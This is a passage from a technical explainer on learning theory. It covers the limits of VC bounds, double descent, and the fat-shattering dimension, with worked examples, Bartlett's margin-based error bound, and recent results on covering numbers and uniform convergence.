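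Every bound that depends only on the architecture and m must hold for this distribution, so none can be much better than the VC bound. Changing the learning algorithm doesn't remove this limit. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), minimising the training error is optimal in the worst case when labels may be noisy. Without noise, it needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best possible method.

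Letting a bound depend on the trained function does not solve the problem in general. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They consider formulas that estimate the test error from the class, the training sample and the learned function. When the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, no such formula can guarantee an estimate much closer than 1/8 to the true test error for all algorithms and distributions. In the proof, the estimate fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. But most labellings of a shattered set have no pattern, unlike the labels on photographs of cats and lorries. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm.

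The bound is loose for data met in practice, partly because the worst distribution changes with the sample size. In the construction above, the rare points must become rarer as m grows, whereas in practice the data source stays the same. Bousquet and colleagues studied learning from a fixed source and proved that every nontrivial class has one of three learning rates. Either the error eventually falls exponentially for every noise-free distribution, or it falls like 1/m for every such distribution, or no single rate holds for all of them. Some classes of infinite VC dimension are learnable at the exponential rate. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to noisy labels, where there are four possible rates.

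This theory explains how learning can be much faster than the VC bound suggests, but it gives no usable bound for a particular network. For example, every finite class has an exponential rate. The proof bounds the chance that a wrong function fits all m examples by N(1 − ε)^m, where N is the number of functions and ε is the smallest error that any wrong function makes. For the small Inception network with 32-bit weights, the logarithm of N can be as large as 37 million. The bound is then uninformative unless m is far above 37 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

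The other reason is that the VC dimension depends on the function class, not on the task. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that one architecture can learn target functions of very different complexity with the same number of parameters.

### Double descent

Adding weights to a network that already fits its training data perfectly often makes it better, whereas it should make it worse if the number of weights controlled generalisation. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As the number of parameters grows, the test error first falls and then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Beyond that size, the test error falls again, often below its earlier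 minimum.

The clearest example uses random features, a two-layer network in which training changes only the last layer. With 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits. Adding more features made it better than any model below that threshold. For an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the threshold was near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. That is one weight for each pairing of an image with a class.

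Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the size of the weights. At the threshold, very few solutions fit the data, and they need large coefficients. A larger class contains more functions that fit, some of them smoother, and the training method they used for random features finds the one with the smallest coefficients. The chosen function can therefore become simpler as the class grows. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the suitably scaled norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

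In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in deep image classifiers and in transformers for translation, most strongly when some training labels were wrong. With correct labels, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, but it peaked on CIFAR-100 even without added noise. When they trained large networks of fixed size for longer on noisy labels, test error fell, rose and fell again, although the number of weights and the VC dimension stayed the same. They therefore proposed replacing the weight count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number depends on the data and the training time as well as the architecture.

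*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that double descent depends on plotting error against parameter count, should not be expected under suitable regularisation, and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It is also not unique to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which denies that generalisation needs rethinking, traces it back three decades before Belkin and colleagues. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), rigorous accounts of the peak exist for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but the situation for deep nonlinear networks is "more complex".

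Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, repeated the original experiments and found a flaw in the one that trained an ordinary network on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues had started small networks from the trained weights of slightly smaller ones and large networks from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the method changed, so it may be an artefact. With random starting weights throughout, Allerbo and Schön still found double descent on CIFAR-10 when they plotted error against the number of hidden units. It disappeared when they used their own measure of complexity, which is high when a network can adjust its outputs for different inputs independently. This measure eventually fell as the networks grew. For random features, the second descent remained even with the new measure.

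In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ways of choosing a predictor while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with all labels random, and measured the test loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label. The lowest possible expected loss here is log 10, or about 2.303, which a predictor achieves by giving every class the same probability. Near the threshold, ordinary training reached a loss of 8.659. An average over eight runs of a noisy training method, which approximates a weighting of all plausible networks, stayed at 2.303. The average is not a network in the class, but the comparison shows that the peak in test loss does not follow from the architecture alone.

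Whether a large language model has more weights than training examples depends on whether an example is a token or a whole sequence. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by training small transformers on random strings. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Double descent began when the data contained more bits than the model could store.

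If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter also held for Llama 3.1 405B, which is a long extrapolation, the model could memorise about 1.5 trillion random yes/no labels. This is several hundred times the number of sequences in its training data, but about a tenth of the number of tokens. The model could presumably fit one random label per sequence as easily as Inception fit random labels, but ordinary training would probably fail to fit one per token.

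## What does the fat-shattering dimension measure?

Unlike the VC dimension, the fat-shattering dimension takes the size of a network's output into account. It is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way when each output must be at least γ away from a threshold. This number depends on γ, so the measure is a function, fat(γ), not a single number.

### The definition

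A class γ-shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_k if there are real numbers r₁, …, r_k, one threshold for each input, with the following property. For each of the 2^k patterns of "above" and "below", some function f in the class satisfies

- f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at every input where the pattern has "above", and
- f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at every input where it has "below".

The thresholds must be the same for every pattern, though the function can differ. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters, or infinity if it γ-shatters sets of every size. As with the VC dimension, the class only has to shatter one set of that size.

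Suppose there are only two possible inputs, and a class consists of four functions with these outputs:

| Input | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With the thresholds r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 3, the four functions produce all four patterns. The outputs at x₁ are 2 away from the threshold, and those at x₂ are 0.5 away. The class therefore γ-shatters both points if γ is at most 0.5. For γ between 0.5 and 2 it γ-shatters only x₁, and for larger γ it γ-shatters neither point.

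The pseudo-dimension, which David Pollard introduced in 1984, has the same individual thresholds but no required distance. The three measures compare as follows:

| | VC dimension | Pseudo-dimension | Fat-shattering dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on | signs of outputs | outputs | outputs and γ |
| Threshold | zero for every point | one for each point | one for each point |
| Required distance from threshold | none | none | at least γ |
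| Value for the four functions | 1 | 2 | 2, 1 or 0, depending on γ |
| Effect of multiplying all outputs by 1,000 | none | none | new fat(γ) = old fat(γ/1,000) |

The VC dimension of the four functions is only 1 because all outputs at x₂ are positive.

Geometrically, each function's outputs on k inputs form a point in k-dimensional space. The thresholds form another point, and the k planes through it perpendicular to the axes divide the space into 2^k regions. For the pseudo-dimension, the class needs a function in each region. For fat(γ), it needs a function beyond each corner of a cube with sides of length 2γ centred on the threshold point.

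fat(γ) never increases with γ, because any function whose outputs are at least γ from the thresholds also meets the requirement for every smaller distance. Anthony and Bartlett (1999) prove in *Neural Network Learning* that the fat-shattering dimension is never larger than the pseudo-dimension and approaches it as γ shrinks to zero. This limit can be infinite even when fat(γ) is finite at every positive γ.

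If all outputs are 0 or 1, fat(γ) equals the VC dimension for every γ up to 1/2, because a threshold of 1/2 is 1/2 away from both outputs. For γ above 1/2, fat(γ) is zero, since no two outputs differ by as much as 2γ.

Papers define γ differently. In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) require a distance of only γ/2 on each side, so their dimension at scale γ is fat(γ/2) in the notation used here. They therefore state that it equals the VC dimension for 0/1-valued classes at scales below 1. A bound proportional to 1/γ² in the notation used here has a constant four times as large in theirs.

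### Where the measure comes from

According to Anthony and Bartlett, George Lorentz used quantities closely related to the fat-shattering dimension in his work on approximation theory, and Vladimir Tikhomirov attributed those quantities to Andrey Kolmogorov. Kearns and Schapire (1994) later introduced the dimension to learning theory in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*. They studied problems such as weather forecasting, where a learner sees only whether it rained but has to estimate the probability of rain.

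Kearns and Schapire proved that if a class shatters d points with a distance w on each side, any algorithm that reliably estimates the probabilities to within w needs at least about 0.18d examples. They also explained why such a theorem has to include the distance. The class of all functions whose only values are 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w can produce every pattern on any set of points, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs. But a learner that tolerates an error of w can answer 1/2 everywhere without seeing any data. The fat-shattering dimension reflects this, since it is infinite for γ up to w and zero for larger γ.

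Kearns and Schapire left open whether the measure could also give general upper bounds on the number of examples needed for learning. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues showed that it can in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, first presented in 1993. For functions with outputs in a bounded range, they proved that sample averages converge uniformly to true averages, whatever the data distribution, exactly when fat(γ) is finite at every γ. A finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for this but not necessary. The measure's present name appears in the title of *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994), which gives a similar characterisation for learning with the average absolute error, without assuming that any function in the class fits the data.

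These early results were loose by constant factors in the scale, and Aiyer and colleagues removed the last of these factors for uniform convergence. In the notation used here, fat is finite at every scale above γ exactly when, for large enough samples, every function's sample average is within 2γ of its true average, up to an arbitrarily small extra error. The factor of 2 is needed because a function in the two-valued class can equal 1/2 − w on the sample and 1/2 + w everywhere else, so its sample and true averages can differ by almost 2w however large the sample is.

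### Why each point has its own threshold

Because each point can have its own threshold, fat(γ) can be larger than the VC dimension of the signs. Kearns and Schapire's example is the class of non-decreasing functions with values from 0 to 1, such as the share of people who would call someone of a given height tall. With one common threshold, this class cannot shatter two points, because no non-decreasing function is above the threshold at the left point and below it at the right point.

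With individual thresholds, the class can shatter more points, as long as the thresholds rise from left to right. Each point then needs its own band of outputs of height 2γ, and the bands must not overlap. Since the outputs run from 0 to 1, there is room for 1/(2γ) bands, rounded down, which gives ten points for γ = 0.05. The number grows without limit as γ shrinks, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. This extra richness matters to a learner that has to estimate probabilities, but one that only has to decide whether the probability exceeds one half faces a class of VC dimension 1.

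Allowing each point its own threshold has a limited effect at any fixed scale. Alon and colleagues show that, for outputs between 0 and 1, fat(γ) is at most 2⌈1/(2γ)⌉ − 1 times the dimension defined with a common threshold and a distance of γ/2, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At γ = 0.05 this factor is 19.

For many classes, setting all the thresholds to zero does not change the fat-shattering dimension. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, prove this for every class that contains (f − g)/2 whenever it contains f and g. Given a set of shattered points, let f produce any chosen pattern and g the opposite pattern. At a point where f must be above the threshold r, f is at least r + γ and g is at most r − γ, so (f − g)/2 is at least γ. At every other point, (f − g)/2 is at most −γ. These new functions therefore shatter the same points with all thresholds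 at zero.

In such a class, fat(γ) is at most the VC dimension of the signs of its functions. The non-decreasing functions do not satisfy the condition, because the difference of two of them can decrease. The smooth and linear functions in the next two examples satisfy it.

### Functions with a limited slope

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, this limits how closely shattered points can be packed, as Hou, Samaras and colleagues (2016) explain in *Neural Networks with Smooth Adaptive Activation Functions for Regression*. For any two shattered points, some pattern has "above" at the point with the higher threshold (or at either point, if the thresholds are equal) and "below" at the other. The function for this pattern must differ by at least 2γ between the two points, so they are at least 2γ/L apart.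 The interval therefore holds at most 1 + L/(2γ) shattered points.

With L = 10 and γ = 1, the points must be at least 0.2 apart, so fat(1) is at most 6. With γ = 0.1, the minimum spacing is 0.02 and the limit is 51. The class reaches both limits, because we can place points 2γ/L apart, choose +γ or −γ at each one, and join the values with straight lines of slope at most L. The VC dimension is infinite, because a function that zigzags between tiny positive and negative values can produce any labels on any number of points without exceeding that slope.

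Anthony and Bartlett derive nearly the same formula for functions from [0,1] to [0,1] that may jump but whose total rise and fall is at most V. Shattered points can then be arbitrarily close together, so the proof adds up changes in the functions' values instead of distances between points. It takes one function that follows the pattern "above, below, above, …" and another that follows the opposite pattern. Between neighbouring points, the two functions together change by at least 4γ, whatever the thresholds are. With k points, one of them therefore has a total rise and fall of at least 2γ(k − 1), so k is at most 1 + V/(2γ).

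A limit on the slope is much less useful when a function has many inputs. In an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a grid with spacing 0.2 has 6^n points. Any choice of +1 or −1 at these points extends to a function with L = 10 on the whole cube, so fat(1) is at least 6^n. This lower bound is 36 in two dimensions and about 60 million in ten. For a fixed n, the general upper bound of Hou and colleagues also grows like (L/γ)^n. Smoothness alone therefore gives no useful limit on the fat-shattering dimension for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

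### Linear functions with small weights

For linear functions, fat(γ) has a limit that does not depend on the number of inputs at all. Consider the functions f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and the inputs have length at most R. Then

fat(γ) ≤ (BR/γ)².

Attias and Kontorovich credit this bound to Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor (1999). Its proof averages over random signs.

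Suppose the class γ-shatters x₁, …, x_k. Half the difference of two weight vectors of length at most B also has length at most B, so we can set all thresholds to zero. For each choice of signs y₁, …, y_k, there is then a weight vector w for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at every point. Adding up these k inequalities gives

kγ ≤ w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k) ≤ B‖y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k‖.

The last step holds because the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths.

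Now let coin tosses determine the signs yᵢ. The squared length of the sum is the sum of the k terms ‖xᵢ‖² and the cross terms yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The cross terms average zero because yᵢyⱼ is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The average squared length is therefore at most kR², so for at least one choice of signs the sum is no longer than R√k. For that choice, kγ ≤ BR√k, which gives k ≤ (BR/γ)².

For some pattern of labels, the signed inputs largely cancel when added together. Giving every point a margin of γ on this pattern would require a long w, and with too many points the required length exceeds the limit B.

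The bound is exact, apart from rounding, if there are enough dimensions. If k inputs have length R and are at right angles to one another, the weight vector (γ/R²)(y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k) gives an output of yᵢγ at each xᵢ. Its length is γ√k/R, which is within the limit B as long as k is at most (BR/γ)².

For million-dimensional inputs of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most 10, fat(1) is therefore 100, whereas the VC dimension is 1,000,000. The gap narrows quickly as γ decreases. The fat-shattering dimension is 10,000 at γ = 0.1 and reaches the VC dimension at γ = 0.01.

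Adding an offset b to the linear function has little effect on the fat-shattering dimension, even if b can be any number. For γ up to BR, Attias and Kontorovich bound the dimension in this case by about 6.7(BR/γ)² or n + 1, whichever is smaller.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) improves the bound for data that vary a great deal in a few directions and little in all others. If the inputs have length at most R once k directions are left out, and the weight vectors have length at most 1, then fat(γ) is at most (3/2)(R²/γ² + k + 1). Suppose the inputs have a million dimensions, with a length of up to 100 across ten of them and up to 1 across the rest. At γ = 0.1, the bound from the overall length and the bound from the number of dimensions are both about a million, while the combined bound is 166.

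### Infinite VC dimension, tiny fat-shattering dimension

The Lipschitz functions show that fat(γ) can be finite at every γ even when the VC dimension is infinite. Alon and colleagues give an example with a much sharper contrast, in which the inputs are the positive integers and the class contains every function whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x).

If an output of zero means −1 and a positive output means +1, this class shatters every finite set of integers, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a set can be γ-shattered only if the outputs at each point can differ by at least 2γ. This requires e^(−x) ≥ 2γ, or equivalently x ≤ ln(1/(2γ)). All integers up to that limit form a γ-shattered set, with thresholds halfway between 0 and e^(−x). So fat(γ) is ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down, or zero if this is negative. For example, fat(0.01) is 3.

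The three examples grow at very different rates as γ shrinks:

| | Lipschitz functions on [0,1], L = 10 | Linear functions, B = 10, R = 1, a million dimensions | Functions between 0 and e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fat(1) | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| fat(0.1) | 51 | 10,000 | 1 |
| fat(0.01) | 501 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| fat(0.001) | 5,001 | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| VC dimension | infinite | 1,000,000 | infinite |

### Why the scale means nothing without a limit on size

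Each of the three examples limits the slope, the weights or the outputs. Without such a limit, fat(γ) can be the same at every γ. Anthony and Bartlett prove that if a class is closed under multiplication by constants, fat(γ) equals the pseudo-dimension at every γ, and their proof needs only positive constants.

Suppose the class can produce every above/below pattern on some finite set of points, by however small a distance. We need only one function for each pattern, so there are finitely many outputs and a smallest distance γ₀ between an output and its threshold. (If an output lies exactly on its threshold, we first lower that threshold slightly.) Multiplying all these functions and thresholds by γ/γ₀ makes the smallest distance γ. For example, multiplying by 1,000 turns a smallest distance of 0.001 into 1. The scaled functions also belong to the class, so the class γ-shatters the same points.

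If a network's last unit outputs a weighted sum and there is no limit on that unit's weights and bias, scaling them scales every output by the same factor. For such a network, fat(γ) is therefore as large as the pseudo-dimension at every scale, and the bounds on the pseudo-dimension are of the same order as those on the VC dimension. After their experiments with random labels, Zhang and colleagues could extend their objection to the fat-shattering dimension of unrestricted networks, because such a network, if it can fit any labels, can also fit them with a margin of any size.

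Adding a final sigmoid does not solve the problem, although it confines outputs to the range from 0 to 1. As the last unit's weights grow, its output approaches 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 when the sum is negative. The network therefore γ-shatters any set that it shatters by sign, for every γ below 1/2, with thresholds of 1/2. (If any sums are exactly zero, a small change in the bias makes them nonzero.) In the example of Alon and colleagues, the limit on outputs prevents large sets from being γ-shattered because it falls below 2γ at all but a few inputs.

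The size of the weights or outputs relative to γ matters in every case. For example, the linear bound (BR/γ)² stays the same if B and γ both double. A margin of 1 therefore means much less for a network with enormous weights, such as the bit-extraction networks, than for one with small weights. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …*, Bartlett (1996) showed that two-layer sigmoid networks with bounded weights have a finite fat(γ) at every γ, even when the number of hidden units is unlimited and the VC dimension is infinite.

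## How does the fat-shattering dimension lead to a bound on test error?

A class with a small fat-shattering dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels with wide margins, so wide margins on a large training sample are evidence of a real regularity. In 1996, Bartlett turned this reasoning into a bound on test error. Fix a margin γ between 0 and 1 before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then has a test error of at most

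(fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + √((2/m)(d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))),

where d = fat(γ/16) and ln is the natural logarithm.

The VC bound has the same form, but its first term counts only the training examples that the function misclassifies, and its d is the VC dimension. Bartlett's first term also counts correct predictions whose output is within γ of zero, so it is never smaller than the training error. But Bartlett's d can be finite when the VC dimension is infinite.

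This does not contradict the lower bounds that make the VC bound nearly optimal. Bartlett points out that those bounds apply to methods that use only the proportion of misclassified examples in the sample, and margins are additional information. Vapnik had already used the size of outputs in this way for linear classifiers. John Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and two colleagues extended the idea to general function classes, but only for functions with no training errors.

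Networks of the time usually learned by minimising the squared difference between output and label, which often produces large margins as a side effect. An example with a margin below some α < 1 has a squared error of at least (1 − α)², so if the average squared error is s, at most a fraction s/(1 − α)² of the examples have a margin below α. With s = 0.01 and α = 0.5, that is at most 4%.

### From infinitely many functions to a finite cover

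The VC proof works by counting the labellings that a class produces on two samples together. With real-valued functions, the corresponding count can be infinite because the outputs can take infinitely many values, but a margin of γ lets us replace each function with an approximation.

The proof begins by clipping the function's outputs to the interval [−γ, γ], so values above γ become γ and values below −γ become −γ. A training example then has a margin of at least γ exactly when its clipped output equals its target, which is its label times γ. If the function misclassifies an example, the clipped output is at least γ away from the target.

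Like the VC proof, this proof uses a ghost sample of m further examples in place of the unknown distribution. If a function's test error is far above the fraction of training examples on which its margin is below γ, its error rate on the ghost sample is probably far above that fraction too. The proof therefore has to show that randomly swapping examples between the two samples is unlikely to produce such a difference for any function in the class.

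A cover is a finite set of functions such that, for every function in the class, some member of the set is within a chosen distance of it, called the radius, at every point of the sample. The covering number is the size of the smallest cover. Bartlett covers the clipped functions on the 2m points of both samples, with a radius of γ/2.

Suppose γ = 0.1 and an example has the label +1. If a function f has a margin of at least 0.1 on this example, its clipped output is 0.1, so the nearby cover function g has an output above 0.05. If f misclassifies the example, its clipped output is below zero, so the output of g is below 0.05. A cut-off of 0.05 on g's output therefore separates the two cases. If f makes many more errors on the ghost sample than it has small margins on the training sample, g also falls below the cut-off much more often on the ghost sample than on the training sample.

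We now need to check only the N functions in the cover. For each one, random swaps are exponentially unlikely to produce a large difference. Summing these probabilities adds a term of √((2/m) ln(2N/δ)) to the bound.

### Counting the functions in the cover

The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of labellings in terms of the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues proved a counterpart that bounds the covering number in terms of the fat-shattering dimension.

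To apply the lemma, MLweb's *Margin-based error bound with the fat-shattering dimension* rounds the outputs to multiples of γ/8, which leaves 17 possible levels between −γ and γ. We then take the largest possible set of clipped functions in which any two differ by at least γ/2 at some point. This set is a cover of radius γ/2, because any function at least γ/2 away from every member could be added to it. After rounding, any two members still differ by at least two levels at some point, as the lemma requires.

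The lemma concerns functions on n points with b levels. Suppose the class can realise every above/below pattern, at a distance of at least one level from the thresholds, on no more than d points. Then a collection in which every two functions differ by at least two levels somewhere has fewer than

2(nb²)^⌈log₂ y⌉ members, where y = C(n,1)b + C(n,2)b² + … + C(n,d)b^d.

The proof resembles Pajor's argument for the Sauer–Shelah lemma. It counts shattered sets together with their thresholds:

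1. Take a collection of 2knb² functions and group them into knb² pairs. The two functions in each pair differ by at least two levels at some point. There are only n points, so at least kb² pairs differ at the same point x.
2. There are fewer than b²/2 possible pairs of levels, so more than 2k of these pairs have the same two levels at x, say 3 and 7. This gives two groups of 2k functions, one with the value 3 at x and the other with the value 7.
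3. Within each group, the functions agree at x, so they must differ from one another at the remaining n − 1 points. Each group therefore shatters at least as many sets there as any collection of 2k such functions must.
4. If both groups shatter the same set with the same thresholds, the whole collection also shatters that set with x added and a threshold of 5 at x. This makes up for counting the set twice.

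Making the collection nb² times larger therefore at least doubles the number of sets it shatters. After r rounds, a collection of 2(nb²)^r functions shatters at least 2^r pairs of a set and its thresholds. But there are fewer than y ways to choose at most d points and their thresholds, so r must be less than log₂ y.

With n = 2m and b = 17, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about d log₂(34em/d) ln(578m). Here d is fat(γ/16), because rounding moves an output by at most γ/16, so rounded outputs that are γ/8 from their thresholds come from unrounded outputs that are at least γ/16 away.

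The formula contains a product of two logarithms, whereas the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives only one. In Pajor's proof of that lemma, splitting the class loses no labellings. In the proof of this formula, each split keeps only a small part of the collection, and this loss produces the second logarithm.

### What the bound gives for linear functions

For linear functions with weight vectors and inputs of length at most 1, fat(γ) is at most 1/γ² in any number of dimensions. With γ = 0.1, d is therefore at most 160² = 25,600. The table compares Bartlett's added term with the VC bound for inputs with a million dimensions, using the explicit VC formula from *Mathematical theory of deep learning* and δ = 0.05.

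| Training examples | Bartlett's added term | VC bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The margin bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, but even at a million dimensions it is worse than the VC bound. With a billion examples, it is better than the VC bound only above about 2.2 million dimensions. MLweb's version of the theorem has a factor of 2 in front of the square root and gives a bound of about 7.0 for a million examples.

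Most of the looseness comes from the proof. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is only 100, but measuring it at γ/16 multiplies this by 256, and with a million examples the two logarithms multiply the result by another 259. Without these two factors, the added term would be about 0.014.

At a million examples, the lemma's limit on the covering number is looser than one that needs no lemma. Every clipped output is within γ/2 of either γ/2 or −γ/2, so 2^(2m) functions always suffice for a cover. Using that number reduces the added term from 3.6 to about 1.7, which is still vacuous.

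### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

The theorem requires γ to be chosen in advance, but the most useful γ depends on the margins that training achieves. For example, a linear function trained on a billion examples might have a margin below 0.1 on 1% of them and below 0.2 on 5%. The bound is then 0.19 at γ = 0.1 and 0.14 at γ = 0.2, so the larger γ gives a tighter bound despite the additional margin errors.

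*The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), the full version of the work, makes the bound hold for all γ at once. The usual method is to apply the theorem at γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and divide the permitted failure probability among them as δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. These add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every value in the list. For any other γ, we use the next smaller value in the list. Any example with a margin below that value also has a margin below γ, so the number of such examples does not increase. The value is also more than γ/2, so d is at most fat(γ/32). The term ln(4/δ) grows to at most ln(8/(δγ)).

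For linear functions, halving the scale can quadruple d, but a finer list of scales avoids most of this increase. If each scale is 1% smaller than the one before, d rises by about 2%. The longer list leaves a smaller share of δ for each scale, but the bound depends on δ only logarithmically. In the case with a billion examples, the added term is still 0.18.

### What a finite fat-shattering dimension guarantees

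Covers are also used to prove that, for functions with bounded outputs, uniform convergence holds exactly when fat(γ) is finite at every γ. If fat(γ) is finite only for γ above some value, sample averages still come within a limited distance of the true averages, though finding the exact distance took more than thirty years.

If fat(γ) is infinite, the distance cannot be less than 2γ, for the same reason as in the class of two-valued functions. Since the outputs are bounded, any very large γ-shattered set contains a large subset whose thresholds are almost equal. If such a subset is much larger than the sample and the data are drawn uniformly from it, some function in the class is at least γ below the thresholds at every sampled point and at least γ above them at every other point in the subset.

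In the other direction, Alon and colleagues proved that a finite fat(γ) guarantees convergence to within 24γ. Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, a 1998 paper that they reissued with a correction, lowered the constant from 24 to any value above 4. They also studied agnostic learning, where the class may contain no function that fits the data and the learner only has to come close to the best one. To come within ε of the lowest average absolute error in the class, the learner needs on the order of (1/ε²)(fat(ε/5) log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples. The earlier bound had fat(ε/192) in place of fat(ε/5). If fat(γ) grows like 1/γ², as it does for linear functions, this change of scale alone reduces the dimension by a factor of about 1,500.

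Philip Long found the optimal scale for agnostic learning in 2001, and Aiyer and colleagues found the one for uniform convergence in 2026. In the notation used here, the constants developed as follows:

| Result | Uniform convergence to within | Agnostic learning to within |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues | 24γ | – |
| Bartlett and Long | anything above 4γ | anything above 2γ |
| Long (2001) | – | anything above γ |
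| Aiyer and colleagues | anything above 2γ | anything above γ |
| Limit if fat(γ) is infinite | 2γ | γ |

Up to logarithmic factors, Long's method needed on the order of d/ε³ examples to come within an extra error ε of the optimal scale. Aiyer and colleagues reduced this to d/ε², which is about a hundredth as many examples when ε = 0.01.

The 2023 correction concerns a different theorem in Bartlett and Long's paper, about predicting a function without noise. A learner sees m − 1 values of an unknown function with outputs between 0 and 1 and must predict the next value. The original method used a binary search, testing at each step whether the value was above some threshold. Ishaq Aden-Ali and three colleagues noticed that these tests were reliable for thresholds fixed in advance, but that the later thresholds in a binary search depend on the new input. The new method tests every threshold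 on a fine grid and predicts the share of thresholds that the value seems to exceed. Its average error is at most about D/m + γ, where D is the fat-shattering dimension with one common threshold for all points. For non-decreasing functions, D is 1 at every small γ, so 99 known values are enough to predict the next one with an average error of about 0.01.

### Sharper covering numbers

Bartlett and Long's results missed the optimal scales by a factor of 2 because their covers used only functions in the class. Covers that use functions outside the class can be much smaller. For example, if a class contains every function with the values 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w, the constant function 1/2 is within w of all of them, so it is a cover by itself. But any two different functions in the class differ by 2w at some point, so on n points there are 2^n functions at that distance from one another.

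Aiyer and colleagues therefore construct the cover directly. They choose a threshold in the middle of the output range and label each function's outputs +1 if they are at least γ above it and −1 if they are at least γ below it. Outputs in between get no label. Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran had proved a theorem about partly defined labellings, which implies that a list of about n^(d log n) complete labellings contains, for every function, one that agrees with all its labels. Each label in that complete labelling places an output in the upper or lower part of the range, and the two parts overlap by γ on each side of the threshold. Each repetition of this step inside the parts halves the difference between the radius and γ, so the radius can come arbitrarily close to γ.

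The logarithm of this covering number still grows like log² n for n points. Alon and colleagues had conjectured that log n is enough when fat(γ) is finite at every γ. Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin came close in 2006, with a power of the logarithm just above 1, but at the cost of a larger radius. Aiyer and colleagues settled the question. If γ* is the scale above which fat(γ) is finite, the logarithm of the covering number grows as follows:

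- in proportion to n, for a radius below γ*;
- no faster than log² n, for a radius between γ* and 4γ*;
- no faster than log n, for a radius above 4γ*.

When fat(γ) is finite at every scale, γ* is zero, so the last case applies at every radius. This confirms the conjecture. For some classes, growth of almost log² n is unavoidable between γ* and 2γ*. The exact growth between 2γ* and 4γ* is still unknown.

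The constant in front of log n can be very large, so this does not simply remove a logarithm from Bartlett's theorem. The proof reconstructs each function approximately from its values at k points. There are about n^k ways to choose the points, so the logarithm of the covering number is about k log n. The constant k is roughly the product of fat(γ) and the corresponding dimension of the dual class, in which functions and inputs swap roles. This dual dimension can be exponentially larger than fat(γ).

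For average squared error, *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) avoids the dual dimension. Its scheme stores at most of order d log³(2/α) training examples and extra bits, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to α. From these it can reconstruct a function whose average squared error on the sample is within α of the best in the class, however large the sample is. Combining earlier results gave a size of about d/α². Some dependence on α is unavoidable, since even a class of dimension 1 can need of order log(1/α) stored items. The proof shows that such a scheme exists but doesn't show that it can be computed efficiently.

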